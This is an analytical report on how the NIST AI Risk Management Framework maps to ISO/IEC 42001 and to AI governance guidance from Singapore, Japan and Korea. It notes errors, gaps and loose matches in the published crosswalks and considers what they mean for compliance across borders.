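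GOVERN 1.7, for example, covers processes for decommissioning AI systems safely, without increasing risks or making the organisation less trustworthy. Its only match is B.6.2.6, on operation and monitoring. The corresponding control in Annex A requires an organisation to define what a system needs for ongoing operation, including at least monitoring, repairs, updates and support. Neither the control nor its guidance mentions decommissioning.

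Suppose a bank wants to retire a credit-scoring model that it has monitored and repaired for five years. The bank could have fully met the ISO control and still not achieve the NIST outcome, because it has no plan for the stored data, for other software that uses the scores, or for customers with pending applications.

Decommissioning comes up elsewhere in 42001. Control A.4.6 includes it among the activities for which an organisation must document its staff and their skills, and Annex C, which is purely informative, lists problems with decommissioning as a source of risk. A.4.6 would have been a useful second match, though knowing who will retire a system is only part of a plan. The best way to cover decommissioning is probably through clause 6.1.3, under which an organisation adds its own controls when those in Annex A are not enough.

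### Slips and missing clauses

The 42001 table also contains errors that nobody has corrected on NIST's site. In three places the number and the title of an ISO item do not belong together:

| Subcategory | Item as printed | Actual title of that number |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 3.2 | B.3.2 Management review inputs | AI roles and responsibilities |
| MAP 1.4 | B.2.2 Customers | AI policy |
| MAP 1.5 | 6.1.1 Objective | General |

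For GOVERN 3.2 and MAP 1.5, the number is probably right because the content fits. Clause 6.1.1, for instance, requires criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, and MAP 1.5 is about risk tolerance. MAP 1.4 concerns the business value of a system, and either the AI policy or the item on customers (B.10.4) could be relevant, so a reader cannot tell which was intended. GOVERN 5.2 appears twice with different matches, and a reader who stops at the first row will miss B.6.2.6. MANAGE 1.1 lists the same item twice.

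The table runs from the AI RMF to 42001. An organisation that already follows the AI RMF and now wants a certificate has to read it backwards, looking for ISO requirements that never appear. All 38 items of Annex B are there. Of the 32 lowest-level clauses in clauses 4 to 10, five are missing:

- 4.2, on the needs and expectations of interested parties
- 6.3, on planning changes to the management system
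- 7.5.1 and 7.5.2, on what to document and how to create and update documents
- 8.1, on operational planning and control

These gaps matter because all five clauses are compulsory. The most serious gap is clause 8.1, which requires an organisation to put its chosen controls into practice, check that they work, and control relevant products and services from outside suppliers. It would have fitted GOVERN 6 and MANAGE 3, which deal with third parties. Clause 4.2 would have fitted GOVERN 5, which deals with engagement.

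An organisation may need to do new work to meet even a clause that appears in the table. For example, the table pairs clause 9.2.1, the general clause on internal audits, with MEASURE 4.2 and MANAGE 4.1. Those subcategories concern expert input on measurement results and the monitoring of AI systems after release, so an organisation could satisfy both without ever auditing its management system.

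### What a certified organisation can reuse

An organisation certified to 42001 should already have a lot of material it can reuse for the AI RMF, including an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, criteria for acceptable risk, and records of risk assessments, treatments, impact assessments, audits and management reviews. This material is easiest to reuse for the 12 subcategories that the crosswalk matches only to clauses 4 to 10. These subcategories include GOVERN 1.3 to 1.5 on the risk management process, MAP 1.5 on risk tolerance, and MANAGE 1.2 and 1.3 on prioritising and responding to risks. Records of impact assessments should also help with MAP 1.1, which covers the context and likely effects of a system.

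The organisation should check the scope of its certificate before relying on a match, because Clause 4.3 lets it set the boundaries of its management system. For example, a bank that certified only its fraud detection team would have no certified evidence about a credit-scoring model that another team runs.

If the statement of applicability excludes a control, any AI RMF subcategory that depends on that control needs other evidence. The crosswalk matches MANAGE 3.1, on third-party risks, only to the items on suppliers and on sharing responsibilities, so an organisation that excluded both would have no evidence to carry over for that subcategory.

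For the remaining matches, someone has to compare the ISO record with the wording of the subcategory, especially in MEASURE 2. The crosswalk pairs MEASURE 2.11, under which organisations evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, with two items on impact assessment. An assessment that describes how a hiring tool might disadvantage older applicants could meet the ISO controls without measuring whether it does. The company would probably still have to test the tool and add the results to its file. The guidance on data quality in B.7.4 is closer in one respect, since it includes considering how bias affects fairness and adjusting the data and model, but the crosswalk leaves it out of this row.

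A certificate also has limited value under the EU AI Act. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* catalogue entry lists a European edition of 42001, now available as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. However, a European edition does not by itself create a presumption of conformity.

NIST's revision of the AI RMF will not change the requirements for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. If NIST deletes MEASURE 2.12, which covers environmental impact, a certified company will still have to decide under clause 4.1 of the standard whether climate change is a relevant issue for it.

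## Crosswalks with Singapore, Japan and Korea and their use across borders

Crosswalks match the AI RMF to AI guidance from Singapore, Japan and Korea. None of that guidance binds companies, so the value of these crosswalks depends on whether a company can use the same work to satisfy customers and officials in more than one country.

### AI Verify and the joint crosswalk of 2023

AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, comes with its own software. The regulator IMDA and the country's data protection commission announced it in May 2022. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a data protection think tank, describes the framework in *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*. AI Verify's eleven principles are transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive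 growth with societal and environmental well-being.

Companies assess their systems against these principles in two ways. In a process check, they record the steps they have taken, such as a risk assessment. In a technical test, the software examines the model, for example by measuring whether its error rates differ between groups of people. AI Verify sets no pass mark for either.

IMDA and NIST wrote the first crosswalk together. The table, which NIST (2023) hosts, lists numbered items from AI Verify for each of the AI RMF's 19 categories. The matches are many-to-many. Accountability 9.1.1 appears under both GOVERN 4, on risk culture, and GOVERN 5, on engagement. MEASURE 2, on evaluating AI systems, has items from all eleven of AI Verify's principles. Safety items appear under 14 of the 19 categories.

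According to FPF, this is because the AI RMF is meant to organise the work of managing risk, while AI Verify is meant to assess a system and the practices around it. One process check can therefore support several kinds of risk management. But a company can learn little from matches at this level about what it still has to do. MEASURE 2 alone has 13 subcategories, and the crosswalk does not show which item belongs to which subcategory.

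The table also has a twelfth heading, "Organisational Considerations", which is not among AI Verify's principles. Each of its six items appears once, and they are numbered in the order of the AI RMF's categories. IMDA and NIST probably added them to fill gaps they found while comparing the frameworks.

The crosswalk leaves out AI Verify's technical tests because the AI RMF has no comparable testing software. This is unfortunate because test results are some of the most reusable evidence a company has. FPF points out that AI Verify's fairness tests use metrics that NIST suggests for MEASURE 2.11, and that its explainability tests can help with MEASURE 2.9. A company that followed only the crosswalk could overlook these uses.

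### Down to single actions in 2025

In 2023 AI Verify covered models that classify things or predict numbers, but not generative AI. By May 2025 it covered both, and IMDA matched it to NIST's Generative AI Profile. The Profile divides subcategories into suggested actions. For example, IMDA matched GV-1.1-001, the first action under GOVERN 1.1, to AI Verify's Data Governance 8.3.1.

The table on NIST's website (NIST, 2025) lists 212 such actions from 49 of the 72 subcategories. Every action has at least one match, and 160 have only one. Matches for individual actions are much easier to check than a row that covers a whole category, but the table contains only codes and short headings, so a reader needs both source documents open. GOVERN 1.1 concerns all legal requirements involving AI, so a single item on data governance can cover only part of it.

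Some items do a lot of work. Accountability 9.10.1 is matched to 19 actions in 13 subcategories, spread over all four functions.

The two Singapore crosswalks are also hard to combine, because AI Verify's numbering seems to have changed between them. The 2023 crosswalk matches item 9.5 to the three categories on third parties and otherwise lists it only under MEASURE 2. The 2025 crosswalk matches eight actions on third parties to 9.7.1 instead, and matches 9.5.4 to actions on subjects such as monitoring and incidents. A company that kept its 2023 records by item number would have to re-sort them before using the newer table.

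### Japan's two crosswalks

The Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body founded in February 2024, published two crosswalks that year between the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. NIST's *Crosswalk 1* sets definitions side by side, and *Crosswalk 2* compares concepts.

NIST and Japan's Guidelines define accuracy differently, so the shared word could mislead. NIST defines it as the closeness of a result to the true value, while the Guidelines use it to mean that the AI "works satisfactorily for the requirements". If a company requires a model to be right 75% of the time and it is right 80% of the time, the model is accurate under the Guidelines, even if some of its answers are far from the true value.

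The first crosswalk also records gaps in both documents. The Guidelines do not define validation, explainability, interpretability or privacy, and do not clearly mention resilience as a property of AI systems. The AI RMF does not define four terms that matter in the Guidelines: human-centric, education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. The NIST column also has no definition of accountability, which the Guidelines define as taking practical and legal responsibility for AI.

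The second crosswalk covers 39 topics from NIST's Playbook, a collection of suggestions for putting the AI RMF into practice. It notes differences in six of them:

| Topic | Difference |
|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | The AI RMF adds red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses |
| Deployment | The Guidelines add incentives for reporting problems after release |
| Decommissioning | The AI RMF stresses shutting systems down safely, the Guidelines informing stakeholders afterwards |
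| Diversity | The AI RMF adds expertise from several disciplines |
| Drift, a change in a model's performance over time | The AI RMF adds regular monitoring |
| Pre-trained models | The AI RMF stresses monitoring and controls on third-party technology, the Guidelines security measures, including the removal of poisoned data or models |

The other 33 topics are marked "No differences noted". According to a footnote, this means only that the comparison found no major conceptual difference. Because the topics come from NIST's side, fair competition and innovation have no row.

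Explainability is a good test of that entry, since the first crosswalk found no Japanese definition of it and the second noted no differences. NIST keeps explainability and interpretability separate from transparency, but version 1.0 of the Guidelines, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, places both under transparency. Under the Guidelines, companies should find out what explanations people need and pass this on to the providers and developers who can supply them.

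Explaining AI systems is clearly a goal of both frameworks, so the entry is defensible conceptually. It is less helpful to a bank that must explain why its model refused a loan. A plain reason that satisfies the applicant could meet much of what the Guidelines call for, although they also mention evidence of how the AI operates. Under MEASURE 2.9, the bank would also need to explain and validate the model. A compliance team that read only the second crosswalk would not learn this.

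### A probable error, and newer Guidelines

The "Secure and Resilient" row in the second crosswalk cites Part 2.C.8 of the Guidelines, but that part covers education and literacy. Security is in Part 2.C.5, which the first crosswalk cites for it.

Part 2.C.8 mentions "resilience against risks", but it refers to the resilience of people who have learned about AI, whereas NIST means systems that withstand unexpected events. The shared word is a possible defence of the match, but it would not explain why the row leaves out the principle on security. Part 2.C.8 would fit well in the row for training AI actors, but that row does not cite it.

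The wrong number is therefore almost certainly a mistake, and perhaps a systematic one. The same row cites item B.8 in three appendices, and *AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.01* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2024) describes Part B of each as guidance on the common principles. Other references in the row do point to security measures, so a careful reader can work out the intended match.

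Both crosswalks compare the AI RMF with version 1.0 of the Guidelines, from April 2024. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025) dates version 1.01 to November 2024 and version 1.1 to March 2025. Version 1.2 followed on 31 March 2026, and the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) called it the latest version in its summer newsletter.

The ten common principles have kept their numbers, so references to them still work, but some of the content has changed. Although the first crosswalk notes that the Guidelines have no categories of bias, a footnote in *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, now describes the three that NIST uses. The new version also defines AI agents and physical AI, which a crosswalk from 2024 could not have compared.

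### Korea's crosswalk in both directions

Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) matched its Guidebook for Development of Trustworthy AI to the AI RMF in December 2024, in consultation with NIST. The document, hosted by NIST (2024), has two tables, one starting from the Guidebook's 67 verification items and the other from the AI RMF's 72 subcategories.

The Korean crosswalk can be read from either framework. A Korean developer can look up each item it has completed, an American company that follows the AI RMF can start from its subcategories, and both can see which of their items have no match in the other framework. In the crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, readers have to search backwards to find ISO clauses without a match.

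The first table has 111 links and the second has 107. TTA marked the four extra links with an asterisk and explained that in these cases the Guidebook item is a subset of a broader subcategory. For example, the first table links the item on internal guidelines for AI governance to GOVERN 6.1, which covers third-party risks, but the second table does not list that item under GOVERN 6.1.

The asterisks show how two elements relate, which AI RMF crosswalks rarely do. TTA could have used many more. For example, training for data labellers is only part of the staff training in GOVERN 2.2, but that link appears in both tables without an asterisk.

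Four Guidebook items have no equivalent in the AI RMF:

- visualising the distribution of training data to find errors
- using different kinds of device to make data more diverse
- checking whether developers removed too many features from the data
- examining bias that comes from the user interface

TTA seems too strict in counting two of these items as gaps. It matched the detection of outliers in training data to MAP 2.3, which could also cover a visual check of the same data. It matched bias in source code to MEASURE 2.11, on fairness and bias, but did not match bias in the interface to it.

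In the other direction, 19 AI RMF subcategories have no equivalent in the Guidebook: four in GOVERN, five in MAP, six in MEASURE and four in MANAGE. Many concern organisation-wide decisions, such as how much risk to tolerate, what business value a system has, and whether development should go ahead. Their absence makes sense in a guidebook for people who build AI. A Korean developer adopting the AI RMF would probably find most of its new work in these subcategories.

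The count of 19 depends on a doubtful match. Two Guidebook items ask how developers chose "protected attributes", which in fairness work usually means characteristics such as race or sex. TTA matched both to MEASURE 2.10, which is about privacy. One of them falls under the Guidebook's requirement to remove bias from training data, and TTA matched the next item to MEASURE 2.11.

TTA gives no reason for the match. The most likely explanation is that someone took "protected" to mean protected personal data. Data on race or health raises privacy questions, so MEASURE 2.10 could be a secondary match, but MEASURE 2.11 should be listed too. If both items moved to MEASURE 2.11, which covers fairness, MEASURE 2.10 would have no match and the number of gaps would rise to 20. An American company reading the table now could conclude that the Guidebook's checks cover privacy risk when they mainly concern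 discrimination.

### What the governments promised

Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the country's first crosswalk in *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (2023), which described the two frameworks as interoperable and said that companies would have greater clarity and lower compliance costs. FPF thought the crosswalk opened the way to using such frameworks interchangeably across borders, and that its practical relevance for companies active in both countries "cannot be overstated".

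Neither gives a figure for the savings or names a company that made any. The ministry's announcement came a day after the date on the crosswalk, so the savings could only be a forecast. Testing that forecast would require comparing the hours that similar companies spend on both frameworks with and without the crosswalk.

The evidence that governments use the crosswalks is better. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) explains that the institute built on them when it developed its guides to evaluating AI safety and to red teaming. Guides that start from shared concepts should be easier for foreign companies to follow, but this does not show that a company can submit the same evidence in more than one country.

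For evidence from work under the AI RMF to be used across borders, whoever checks it would have to accept it. TTA would be a natural first body to approach, because it also runs a Korean certification programme for trustworthy AI. Its crosswalk contains no rule on whether work under the AI RMF counts towards a certificate.

Independent comparisons could help test the matches. West, Hubbard and Friedman compared ISO/IEC 42001, AI Verify and the AI RMF for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, and found that the three complement each other. They also found a "meaningful gap" in the literature on what such frameworks have in common, especially in technical controls. A company hoping to save work would need frameworks that can substitute for one another. Complementary frameworks are useful together but are poor substitutes.

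### The AI RMF as a hub

The Japan AI Safety Institute also claims that Japanese companies can use the AI RMF as a link to other countries' guidelines, because those countries have matched their guidelines to it too. The Korean items on protected attributes show how this can go wrong. The Korean crosswalk matches them to MEASURE 2.10, which the Japanese crosswalk matches to privacy. Together, the two crosswalks would match a Korean check for discrimination to Japan's principle on privacy protection, although Japan has a separate principle on fairness.

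Decommissioning shows a different problem. The crosswalks with enough detail to compare treat GOVERN 1.7, on retiring AI systems safely, in four ways:

| Crosswalk | Match for GOVERN 1.7 |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | One item, on operation and monitoring |
| AI Verify (2025) | Accountability 9.4.1 and Security 5.14.1, through two suggested actions |
| Japan's second crosswalk | Two appendix items, with a note on the difference |
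| Korea | No equivalent |

A company that retires a system in all these markets can't tell from the AI RMF reference alone what each framework expects. The Japanese and Korean entries are the most useful here because they show that there is still work to do. The company can use the AI RMF to find the relevant passages in each framework, but it still has to read them.

### Box-ticking

When matches between frameworks are loose, a compliance team could attach an old document to every row of the table and declare the second framework done without carrying out some of its actions. The 2025 Singapore crosswalk would make this easy, since one record for Accountability 9.10.1 could fill 19 rows. The result would look thorough, so the omissions might go unnoticed.

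Defenders of crosswalks can answer that a crosswalk is a guide to reading, not a certificate. NIST's disclaimer and the Japanese footnote on "No differences noted" both support this position. On this view, a team that treats a match as proof without reading the underlying documents has misused the table.

The reply is sound, but it weakens the claims about cost. A reading guide saves time finding the right passage. The larger savings that governments have in mind would come from not doing the same work twice, which requires a match to show how much of one requirement the other covers. The four asterisks in the Korean crosswalk are a small step toward showing this.
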